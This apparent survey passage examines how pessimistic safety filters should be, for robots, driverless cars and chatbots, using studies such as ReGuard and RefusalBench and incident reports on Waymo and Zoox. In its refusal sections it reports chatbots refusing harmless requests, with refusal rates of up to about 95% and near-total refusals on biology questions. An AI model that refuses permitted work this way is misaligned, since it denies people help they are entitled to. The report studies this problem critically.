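| Trust the likelier type | 10.3% | 40.7% | 62.5% |
| Always guard against both types | 5.2% | 22.3% | 8.1% |
| Deception Game | 0.5% | 5.7% | 36.4% |

The Deception Game did best by a wide margin with people who were simply heading somewhere. It also finished nearly every encounter within 10 s, while the policy that always guarded against both types left more than half unfinished. But when an adversary broke the assumption, the Deception Game failed in more than a third of encounters.

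The learned worst-case policy only approximates the exact solution. An exact solution would never fail from a starting position where it could guarantee safety, but the learned policy failed in 22.3% of encounters with an adversary that used only actions the policy was meant to withstand. Some starting positions may have been impossible to keep safe. However, the Deception Game failed in only 5.7% of the same encounters, so errors in the learned worst-case policy are probably part of the explanation. A designer therefore can't assume that training against a worst-case adversary produces worst-case safety, and needs to check the trained policy separately.

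Hu and colleagues also applied the method to a real intersection from Waymo's motion data, replacing the list of types with a trained forecasting model, which gave the game 200 variables. The Deception Game's car got past an adversarial driver who suddenly turned left, while a car that replanned from the latest forecasts collided. This test at a single intersection shows that the method can run at that size, but it is little evidence of how safe the method is there.

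### Influencing people while a backup exists

A robot can also save time by getting people to move out of its way. Pandya and colleagues designed a method called SLIDE to do this only while the robot has a safe backup. Its main input is a model that forecasts what the person will do *given* what the robot plans to do next. It works in four steps:

1. Forecast several ways the person might respond to the robot's plan, with a probability for each.
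2. Discard the responses below a threshold. For the rest, take the range of actions that the model considers likely, and use it as the action bound.
3. Solve the safety game as in the Deception Game, but with an action bound that changes with the robot's plan. The robot must reach a goal as well as avoid collisions.
4. In use, update the forecast at every step and follow the solution.

In the simulated task, the robot and the person each had to pick up one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles, without knowing which object the other wanted. The simulated person preferred a different kind of object from the robot's, so the robot could make them switch to a mug by reaching for a bottle. Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each policy.

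| Robot's policy | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Deception Game method, forecast ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

Planning for future learning saved only 0.1 s here, while using the robot's influence saved another 0.6 s. The difference between 14 and 19 collisions could be due to chance. When Pandya and colleagues replaced the person with one who never changed their mind, SLIDE's collision rate stayed about the same (1.8%). With a person who always went for the object the robot seemed to be targeting, the rate doubled to 3.8%.

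SLIDE's backup protects people less than it may seem to, because the influence model also sets the bound on the human actions that the backup must handle. When the model predicts that the person will give way, the bound leaves out many of the actions the person could take if they don't. On average, SLIDE's bound covered about 40% of the physically possible range of each action, compared with more than 60% when the forecast ignored the robot's plan. If the person is slower or less willing to move than the model predicts, the robot may have no safe response left.

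Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case policy when the forecasts are poor, but that helps only if the robot detects the poor forecasts in time. It would be safer to use the influence model to choose the nominal plan but calculate the backup against a bound that doesn't assume people give way. The vehicle at the kerb could then keep its speed, expecting the person to wait, but only while it can still stop if they don't.

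A robot with a sound backup may still be unfair to the people around it. The simulation measured the robot's time and the collisions, but not the time the person lost by switching objects or any alarm they felt when an arm reached across them. On a road, a vehicle that edges forward until pedestrians step back saves time by making them wait, and they bear most of the physical risk if the forecast is wrong. A designer could include these effects in the robot's objective, but pedestrians have no say in how they are weighted.

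### Interventions that leave the driver in control

When a person operates the machine, a safety filter overrides that person's decisions, and frequent overrides might make drivers feel they have lost control. To test this, Oh and colleagues compared a last-resort filter, a gentler filter and no filter in a study of 83 people using a realistic racing simulator.

Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety. For each possible action $u$ in situation $x$, the estimate $Q(x,u)$ is the smallest distance to a crash or the edge of the track if the car takes that action and then uses its best fallback. $V(x)$ is the value for the best available action. The gentler filter chooses the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

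$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the car could still keep 2 m clear of trouble, the driver's next action may reduce this to 1.8 m but no further. The filter therefore begins with small corrections well before the last safe moment. The last-resort filter waits until $V$ reaches zero and then ignores the driver's input.

The gentler filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's inputs less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers reported significantly more control with it than with the last-resort filter, and no significant loss of control compared with having no filter. It also kept crashes and departures from the track close to zero. Frequent overrides therefore need not take control away from the operator, and a designer who measures only how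 often a filter intervenes could choose the one that drivers like less.

The drivers faced no physical danger in the simulator, and each used a filter for only ten minutes. Oh and colleagues warn that longer use could make drivers rely on the filter and stop improving their own skills.

Compared with no filter, the filter significantly reduced the number of times drivers left the track, but not the number of collisions with other cars. Oh and colleagues had chosen not to train it against an adversarial opponent. Such an opponent could swerve into the car whenever the two were side by side, so a filter that guarded against this would have made overtaking impossible.

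## Applying the procedure to conversation with an AI system

Bajcsy and Fisac extend the safety game to conversations between a person and a chatbot. The chatbot acts by sending messages, and the person acts by replying, buying something or following advice. The chatbot's internal summary of the conversation replaces positions and speeds, and failure becomes an outcome that violates one of the person's critical needs, such as an injury or financial ruin. The action bound is the set of things the person might say or do next.

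### A child, a bowl and a microwave

In one example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl and microwave it, the child may then pick a metal bowl, which can spark and start a fire. A chatbot that plans for this possibility can still help by telling the child to use a microwave-safe bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem about safety filters also applies here, so the guarantee holds only while the person's actions stay within the bound. For language, choosing that bound is most of the difficulty. The table shows how the choice of bound determines which responses are safe.

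| What the bound lets the child do | "Put it in a bowl" | "Use a microwave-safe bowl, not metal" | Refusing to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable bowl | safe | safe | safe |
| Choose a metal bowl unless warned, but give up if refused | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Choose a metal bowl unless warned, and carry on alone if refused | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Ignore warnings and refusals | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

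With the widest bound, no response is safe, so the analysis gives the chatbot no reason to prefer a warning to a refusal. The bound in the third row is more useful because the chatbot must plan for a metal bowl but can still help with the popcorn. This bound excludes a child who understands the warning and ignores it, which fits Bajcsy and Fisac's suggestion that a bound may exclude actions the person knows are harmful. But a child may not know what "microwave-safe" means, and the chatbot can't see the bowl.

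Bajcsy and Fisac suggest building the bound by asking a language model for many different replies a person might give, including hostile ones. The bound then depends on how often the model produces the dangerous behaviour. Suppose 1% of children would use a metal bowl, but only 0.1% of the model's simulated children do. A set of a thousand samples would miss the metal bowl 37% of the time, compared with about once in 23,000 sets if the model were accurate.

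### Learning to recover instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models classify a message as harmful and block it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built one called ReGuard that estimates how close an AI agent will come to failure in the outside world and replaces unsafe actions with safer ones. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learns both the estimate and the replacements by trial and error in simulation. The training moves its estimate $Q$ towards

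$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}$$

Here $z$ is the text the agent has seen, $a$ is its action, $s'$ is the resulting situation and $z'$ is the text it sees next. The distance to failure, $\ell$, could be the gap to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. Because γ is 0.99, the estimate is close to the smallest distance the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose an action leaves a shopper $5 within budget, but even with the best later choices the shopper will end up $2 over. The estimate is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−2) = −1.93, so the guardrail rejects the action before the shopper overspends.

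Unlike Bajcsy and Fisac's game, this formula has no adversary. The user's responses are part of the simulation, so the estimate applies only to users who behave like the simulated one.

Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent steered a car past two obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. The table shows what happened when each guardrail did all the steering. An action was recoverable if the best fallback could still have kept the car safe afterward. The last column gives the share of recoverable actions that the guardrail judged unsafe.

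| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed | Recoverable actions judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 1% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% | not measured |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 94% |

GPT-5 was far more cautious than ReGuard and failed three times as often. Four other general-purpose models reached the goal even less often than GPT-5. When ReGuard erred, it was mostly not cautious enough. It approved 44% of the actions from which its own recovery failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

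The researchers also used ReGuard as a filter on three driving agents. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, that they had retrained to detect when the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, whereas a real car would have kept moving. It did not raise the success rate above that of the unguarded agents. Adding a recovery policy helped little, since LlamaGuard usually detected the danger too late for the car to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents.

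In the second task, an agent could remove up to five items from a shopping cart to keep the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, while the model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

Only the third task included a user. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both training and testing. One version of the driver had no special instructions, and the other, called "urgent", did the opposite of the advice unless the advice sounded particularly urgent.

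| Simulated driver | Advice | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| No instructions | ReGuard, when it detected danger | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Urgent | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Urgent | ReGuard, when it detected danger | 41.6% | 57.1% |

ReGuard intervened in 62% of time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. In a separate test with advice at every step, the training added less. Success rose from 82.4% with the untrained model to 84.9% with ReGuard for the first driver, and from 42.9% to 53.3% for the second, urgent driver.

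The third task was easier than advising a real driver because Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action and, for the urgent driver, told it that only urgent advice would work. The test therefore measured how well ReGuard could phrase known advice for a known type of listener. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest that conformal prediction could supply one afterwards. Their method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks lack.

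### How simulated users differ from real ones

Developers commonly train assistants with language models that play the role of users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises evidence that these models are poor substitutes for people, because their messages are predictable, cooperative and well structured.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 airline and retail customer service tasks, using the same AI agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated users also tended to give all their details at once and to change approach quietly when the agent made a mistake, where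 a person might complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

The participants were playing assigned roles, so customers with real problems might differ even more from the simulations. Some simulators made the tasks easier, but with four models specially trained to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than with real participants. Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models struggled to follow the task instructions.

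People who ask an AI system for advice may leave out information it needs or not use what it tells them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots from 2024, while a control group used whatever they normally would. When the chatbots were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

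In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations, but about half or more of the participants who saw one left it out of their answer. An action bound that assumes people take up correct advice would exclude what many of these users did.

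Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. How often they did so in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right kind of care or none did.

Suppose a shopping assistant forecasts how much a user will spend if they follow its advice, and the user's budget is $50. The designer records how much more than forecast each of 99 real users spends and, for a 5% risk level, uses the 95th smallest figure as the margin. If the margin is $12, the assistant may give the advice only when it forecasts spending of $38 or less. Simulated users who stick closely to the plan might give a margin of $4, which would allow forecasts of up to $46. If $4 is only the 80th smallest figure among the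 real users, about 20% of people with a $46 forecast would go over budget, instead of the intended 5%.

A designer could try to correct for this by treating it as distribution shift, but the shift may be too large. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users asking for help with coding and writing. A simple classifier, given descriptions of users' behaviour, could tell real users from simulated ones with 91% to over 99% accuracy. With equal numbers of each, 91% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82, and a robust margin can only allow for a shift smaller than the risk level. The shift in a single score, such as overspending, could be much smaller, but the designer would need data from real users to find out. Part of the difference may also come from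 the assistant, because the simulated users talked to a different one than the real users did.

Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Mehri and colleagues had more success alternating at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. This mixture came closer to real users than either model alone, though most of the gap remained. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reproduce the terse, commanding style of many real users, and it added thanks and greetings that they seldom used.

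### Refusal as a form of freezing

A chatbot that refuses a harmless request has frozen, much like a robot that finds no safe path through a crowd. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that resembles a violent one. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse harmless ones more often.

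*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in whether the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or tightly controlled pathogen. In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

To measure whether models refuse the right requests, Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate for harmless protein targets from its rate for the riskiest ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, about 95%, so it must have refused more than four-fifths of the requests about harmless targets. Both models refused all of a separate set of 15 requests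 that any safe model should refuse, so Kimi's extra caution gave it no advantage on that test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the riskiest targets.

At the other extreme, three models refused only 1 of 75 attempts at the clearly harmful requests. The main score also has a weakness because it counts refusing the riskiest targets as correct, even though those requests described legitimate research. The researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and treat refusals as an obstacle to automated biology.

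An average refusal rate can hide freezing that affects one group of users, just as average coverage can hide misses. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate filters passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that testing company Vals AI found nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist would have had a very different experience from most users. False alarms had decreased by the next version, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its safety report.

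The fallback to Opus 4.8 is a way to avoid freezing, since the user still gets an answer. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards create friction for harmless users and let them retry on a less capable model. It said its approach was to start conservatively and adjust the safeguards as it learned from real use.

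A model can also learn to give a limited answer instead of refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions", which help as far as safety allows. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and much more helpful than an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its failures were less severe. The popcorn reply that specifies a microwave-safe bowl is one such answer. Safe completions and ReGuard both replace refusal with a safer action, but ReGuard learns from simulated consequences several steps ahead.

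### Distances, worst cases and late harm

A designer can measure in metres how far a forecast of a pedestrian's position was off, but has no agreed unit for errors in forecasting a user's replies. "OK" and "OK, it's on" are almost the same text, but the second means the microwave is already running. Mehri and colleagues found that comparing the raw text of conversations made simulated users look deceptively similar to real ones. They instead had a language model describe how each user made requests, gave feedback and so on, and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. People shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, so the clusters reflect differences in behaviour that people can recognise. But this method can give a difference in politeness as much weight as whether the user ignores a warning. Pandya and colleagues avoid comparing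 replies by measuring distance to failure in metres or dollars, which works only when the designer can express the harm in such units.

Conversation also lacks a physical worst case. When a vehicle's forecast seems unreliable, it can plan for the full 4 m that a person at the kerb could cover, but a user can type anything and misuse almost any advice. Some tasks do allow a limit, as when a payment system caps what a shopping agent can spend, whatever the user says. For other tasks, designers can search for bad cases with a simulated adversary. Bajcsy and Fisac propose training one that stays within the action bound, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users. Such an adversary can reveal failures, but finding none doesn't show that real users can't cause them.

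A chatbot may never learn that its advice caused a fire or that a remark hurt someone, whereas a vehicle can detect a collision at once. This lack of feedback weakens any method that adjusts caution after each miss. If the system counts silence as success, unreported harm will make it less cautious. The lack of feedback also limits the theorem, which covers only failures the chatbot can recognise.

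Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four ways for a chatbot to detect failure: explicit rules, common sense learned from data, direct feedback from users, and inference from a particular user's behaviour. To illustrate common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation about microwaving popcorn that ended with the user's thanks, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. Its answer included three risks: the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe, steam could build up, and four minutes might be too long. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal. A chatbot that treated every such possibility as a failure would flag many harmless conversations as dangerous.

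Even a recorded outcome can be a poor measure of failure. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, an automatic check compared the final database with the expected result. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Harm that builds up over many conversations is even harder to include. Pandya's thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), deals with influence within a single interaction and leaves repeated interactions to future work, so it does not cover a user who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot's advice.

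## Testing whether the level of pessimism is right

A test has to measure safety and lost performance in the same encounters, because a vehicle can do well on either one alone by stopping for everyone at the kerb or for no one. For safety, a designer can count collisions and close approaches and check the coverage of the prediction sets. For lost performance, the designer can measure delay, the override rate, the share of tasks left unfinished, and how much larger the *unsafe set* (the backward reachable set) is than it needed to be.

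Any of these figures can mislead on its own. A low override rate may mean that the robot plans well, or that its safety mechanism fails to step in. In the roundabout simulations by Tian and colleagues, a robot car that relied fully on its human model overrode its planner for 11.3 time steps per encounter with a distracted driver, about a quarter as many as a car that also estimated model confidence. But only the first car had collisions. Average delay can also mislead if it covers only completed trips, because it then leaves out the trips on which the robot froze.

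### Drawing the trade-off curve

Most methods have one setting that controls pessimism, such as the risk level or the threshold for discarding unlikely actions. The designer can draw a trade-off curve by running the same encounters at several values of this setting and plotting failures against lost performance.

For the vehicle at the kerb, suppose that 1,000 people stand at distances spread evenly from 0 to 4 m from its path. The vehicle brakes whenever the margin around a person reaches the path. With the margins from the 99 calibration encounters, the curve has these points:

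| Risk level | Margin | People who leave the margin | People the vehicle brakes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 m | 100 | 200 |
| 5% | 1.1 m | 50 | 275 |
| 1% | 2.6 m | 10 | 650 |
| Physical limit | 4 m | 0 | 1,000 |

Lowering the risk level from 10% to 5% adds 1.5 stops for each miss it prevents. Lowering it from 5% to 1% adds about nine stops per miss prevented, and going from 1% to the physical limit adds 35. A fuller test would also separate needless stops from those that prevented a collision, and harmless misses from dangerous ones.

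A single point on the curve can't show which of two planners is better. Suppose planner A misses 20 people in 1,000 and stops for 400, while planner B misses 40 and stops for 300. B may have a better human model, or its designer may simply have accepted more risk. To find out, A's designer can relax it until it also misses 40 people. If A then stops for fewer than 300, it is the better planner at that level of risk, and if it stops for more, B is. The curves may also cross, so that one planner is better at strict settings and the other at loose ones.

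The position of each point also depends on the people in the test. In Tian and colleagues' roundabout, estimating model confidence reduced interventions greatly with drivers who followed the model but hardly at all with distracted drivers. With an equal mix of the two, the reduction would be 29%. Luck can distort the result as well. A designer who tries ten settings and reports the best one will tend to pick a setting that happened to suit the encounters tested, so the final figures should come from new encounters.

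### Replaying recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues also tested their method on 200 encounters between pairs of cars, taken from a public collection of recorded traffic. They treated one car in each pair as the robot and the other as the human driver. As they replayed the two recorded paths, they calculated three unsafe sets at each time step:

- The *full set* allowed the human driver every physically possible acceleration and turn.
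- The *confidence-based set* used their own method.
- The *least conservative set* used hindsight. It allowed only the range of accelerations and turns that the driver really used over the next 2 s.

They compared the areas of the full set and the confidence-based set with the area of the least conservative set. If the least conservative set covers 20 m² and another covers 30 m², the larger set is 50% over-conservative. They also counted the encounters in which the recorded cars entered each set. The confidence-based set did much better than the full set on both measures, so it was closer to the way people drive.

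However, human drivers entered even the least conservative set. Tian and colleagues give two reasons. The way they built the action bound lets a driver who brakes hard for a moment keep braking that hard for the full 2 s, and they assume a worst-case adversary in the safety game.

Two hundred encounters are too few to establish Tian and colleagues' conclusion that robots could be more efficient while staying as safe as human drivers, though it may be true. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. Drivers can therefore take real risks in 200 encounters without anyone crashing. When a recorded driver enters the unsafe set, either the set is too pessimistic or the driver took a risk and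 happened not to crash.

### People who cannot react

A replay shows when a safety controller would step in, but not what would happen next, because the recorded people act the same way whatever the controller does. Tian and colleagues stopped each replay as soon as the cars entered the unsafe set.

Because recorded people do not react to the robot, a replay can make it look worse than it is, as when recorded pedestrians walked into Lekeufack and colleagues' stopped robot. A replay can also make the robot look better than it is, because a recorded driver who slowed down for the original car will slow down for the robot too, however it drives. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) warn in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* that testing on replays may exaggerate a robot's influence over other people. For example, a person who waited at the kerb in the recording because a car was passing at full speed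 will also wait in a replay where the vehicle slows to 2 m/s, though a real person might take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

Simulated people can react, but they may behave unrealistically. When Nakamura and colleagues moved a forecasting model from recorded drives to simulated traffic, its average position error rose by about two-thirds. Road tests involve real people who react, but dangerous events are rare, and waiting for them puts people at risk. Stoler and colleagues note that researchers call this shortage of dangerous examples the "curse of rarity".

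### Counting the errors that change a decision

Many forecast errors make no difference to what a robot does. Nakamura and colleagues give three examples in which a robot car forecasts other vehicles badly. In the first, it expects parked cars to turn, but this doesn't affect its driving. In the second, it expects a stranded truck to move, so it isn't cautious enough and collides. In the third, it expects nearby cars to change lanes, so it drives inefficiently and loses time.

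To find such errors automatically, they measure *regret*, the gap between what the robot did and the best it could have done had it known how people would behave:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{a} P(a) - P(a_{\text{taken}}), \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a')}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the score that action $a$ would have earned given what the people really did. The second formula converts the scores into probabilities, so regret lies between 0 and 1.

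Suppose the person at the kerb stays put, and the vehicle's scores are 2 for passing and 0 for braking, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Passing has zero regret, even if the forecast of the person's position was off by a metre. Braking has a regret of 0.76. If the person steps out instead, so that passing scores −8 and braking 0, passing has a regret of almost 1.

Nakamura and colleagues use probabilities because raw scores can be hard to compare between situations. By raw score, the car's collision near the stopped truck had a regret of 11.4, slightly lower than the 11.7 for a sharp swerve at an intersection. With probabilities, the collision ranked higher, at 0.56 against 0.34. But the conversion can understate how bad an outcome is. At the kerb, hitting the person loses four times as many points as braking needlessly, yet its regret after conversion is only 1.3 times as high.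 Regret is therefore useful for finding encounters to inspect, but not for deciding how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one collision.

From 96 simulated driving scenes, the researchers compared the 20 with the highest regret to the 20 with the largest average position error. The two sets shared only 35% of their scenes. One scene had a large position error mostly because the forecasting model kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes. The researchers then retrained the model on different selections of scenes and tested it on held-out scenes. The table shows the collision cost in the three held-out scenes with high regret.

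| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Of the sets of 20 scenes, the high-regret set was clearly the most useful, although using all 76 scenes worked better. The exact figures mean little because there were only three test scenes.

Regret has the same weakness as a replay, because it scores actions the robot did not take by assuming that everyone else would have behaved as they did. It also ignores luck. If a person runs towards the road and stops just short of it, the regret of a vehicle that drove past may be zero, although its forecast was dangerously wrong. A designer can catch some of these cases by also calculating what would have happened if the person had kept going, as Stoler and colleagues did for traffic. The designer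 also has to decide how many scenes to flag, since taking the worst 20 produces 20 "failures" even if the robot did well in all of them.

### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

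$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 million | one in a hundred million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% would then take about 4,700 trials. Comparing two systems is harder. A designer needs about 2,300 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

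These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand repeats of one cut-in provide little evidence about other manoeuvres. After a software update, the old trials count as evidence only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

Excess caution is much quicker to measure than collision risk because it occurs in ordinary encounters. Tian and colleagues ran 20 encounters per test, which was enough to show a large fall in the override rate but not to show that collisions were rare. A team that adjusts its system after every small trial can therefore see the benefit of lowering pessimism almost at once, while the harm may not appear until thousands of encounters later.

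The numbers are even larger for driving. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' comparison had one police-reported crash with a pedestrian about every 12 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 36 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 to 2024 and had one such crash. This suggests a rate 76% below that of human drivers, but the uncertainty ranges from 97% below to 69% above. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which gives an estimated rate 19% above that of human drivers, with even wider uncertainty.

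### When braking causes a crash

The clearest official evidence of harm from excess caution concerns Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated sudden braking by Zoox vehicles, and its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users such as motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles and acknowledged that it "may have reacted over-cautiously".

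Shepardson and Sophia (2025) describe two situations that led to the needless braking. In one, the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near a crosswalk beside the vehicle. In the other, a motorcyclist or cyclist was approaching quickly from behind, and the software wrongly predicted a collision. Braking hard in front of a fast-approaching rider makes that collision more likely. Zoox corrected the software in November 2024 and reported no further cases.

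Hard braking can also hurt the people inside the car. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, some of whom needed months off work.

It is less clear whether caution causes many crashes across a whole fleet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Half of these happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where its model of people probably made no difference. Six happened while the Waymo was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in this period, so rear-end crashes while giving way occurred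 less than once every 16 million miles.

Some of those six stops may have been necessary. In August 2026, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that police cited the driver for following too closely. The citation doesn't establish whether the Waymo needed to brake or could have braked more gently.

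If needless braking were a major problem for Waymo, other drivers should hit its cars from behind unusually often. Teoh and colleagues instead found a rate 40% below that of human-driven cars. But this estimate is based on 13 crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's total crash rate was 68% lower, so its advantage may be smaller for rear-end hits than for other crashes. Some needless braking could explain that, but a simpler explanation is that a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

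Understanding AI judged that Waymo's own mistakes in the 78 crashes almost always came from excess caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. One car entered a motorway by mistake and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. A driver swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo had stopped because it was not qualified to drive on motorways, so a better model of people would not have kept it moving.

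### When the cars are not cautious enough

The same review found one crash in which a moving Waymo hit a person and might have been too bold. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child near a primary school at drop-off time. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact and that a human driver could not have stopped as quickly. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. The car could be judged against an average human driver's reaction time, or by whether a careful driver would already have slowed down for children who might run out.

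Complaints describe many more cases that did not end in a serious crash. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents reported close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. The investigation also covered Waymos that froze across the city during a power cut, so the same fleet was apparently too bold in some situations and too cautious in others. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Complaints alone cannot show how common such incidents are, because people report alarming encounters and not the ones that go well.

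Zoox has also had problems with both too much caution and too little. Two months after the recall for needless braking, Carrier Management (2025) reported that a Zoox robotaxi had braked hard but still hit a car. Zoox found that the fault occurs when its vehicle is travelling at more than 40 mph and another car edges out of a driveway.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because of problems at closed motorway lanes and at intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had banned the cars from its motorways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to pass a moving police roadblock. A car that can predict where an officer will walk can still fail to interpret the officer's directions.

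Despite these cases, Waymo's overall figures are good. The company estimates that, through 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These figures combine many versions of the software, from before and after the company made its cars more assertive. Separate figures for each version would give separate points on the trade-off curve and could show whether assertiveness made pedestrians less safe.

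### What public records leave out

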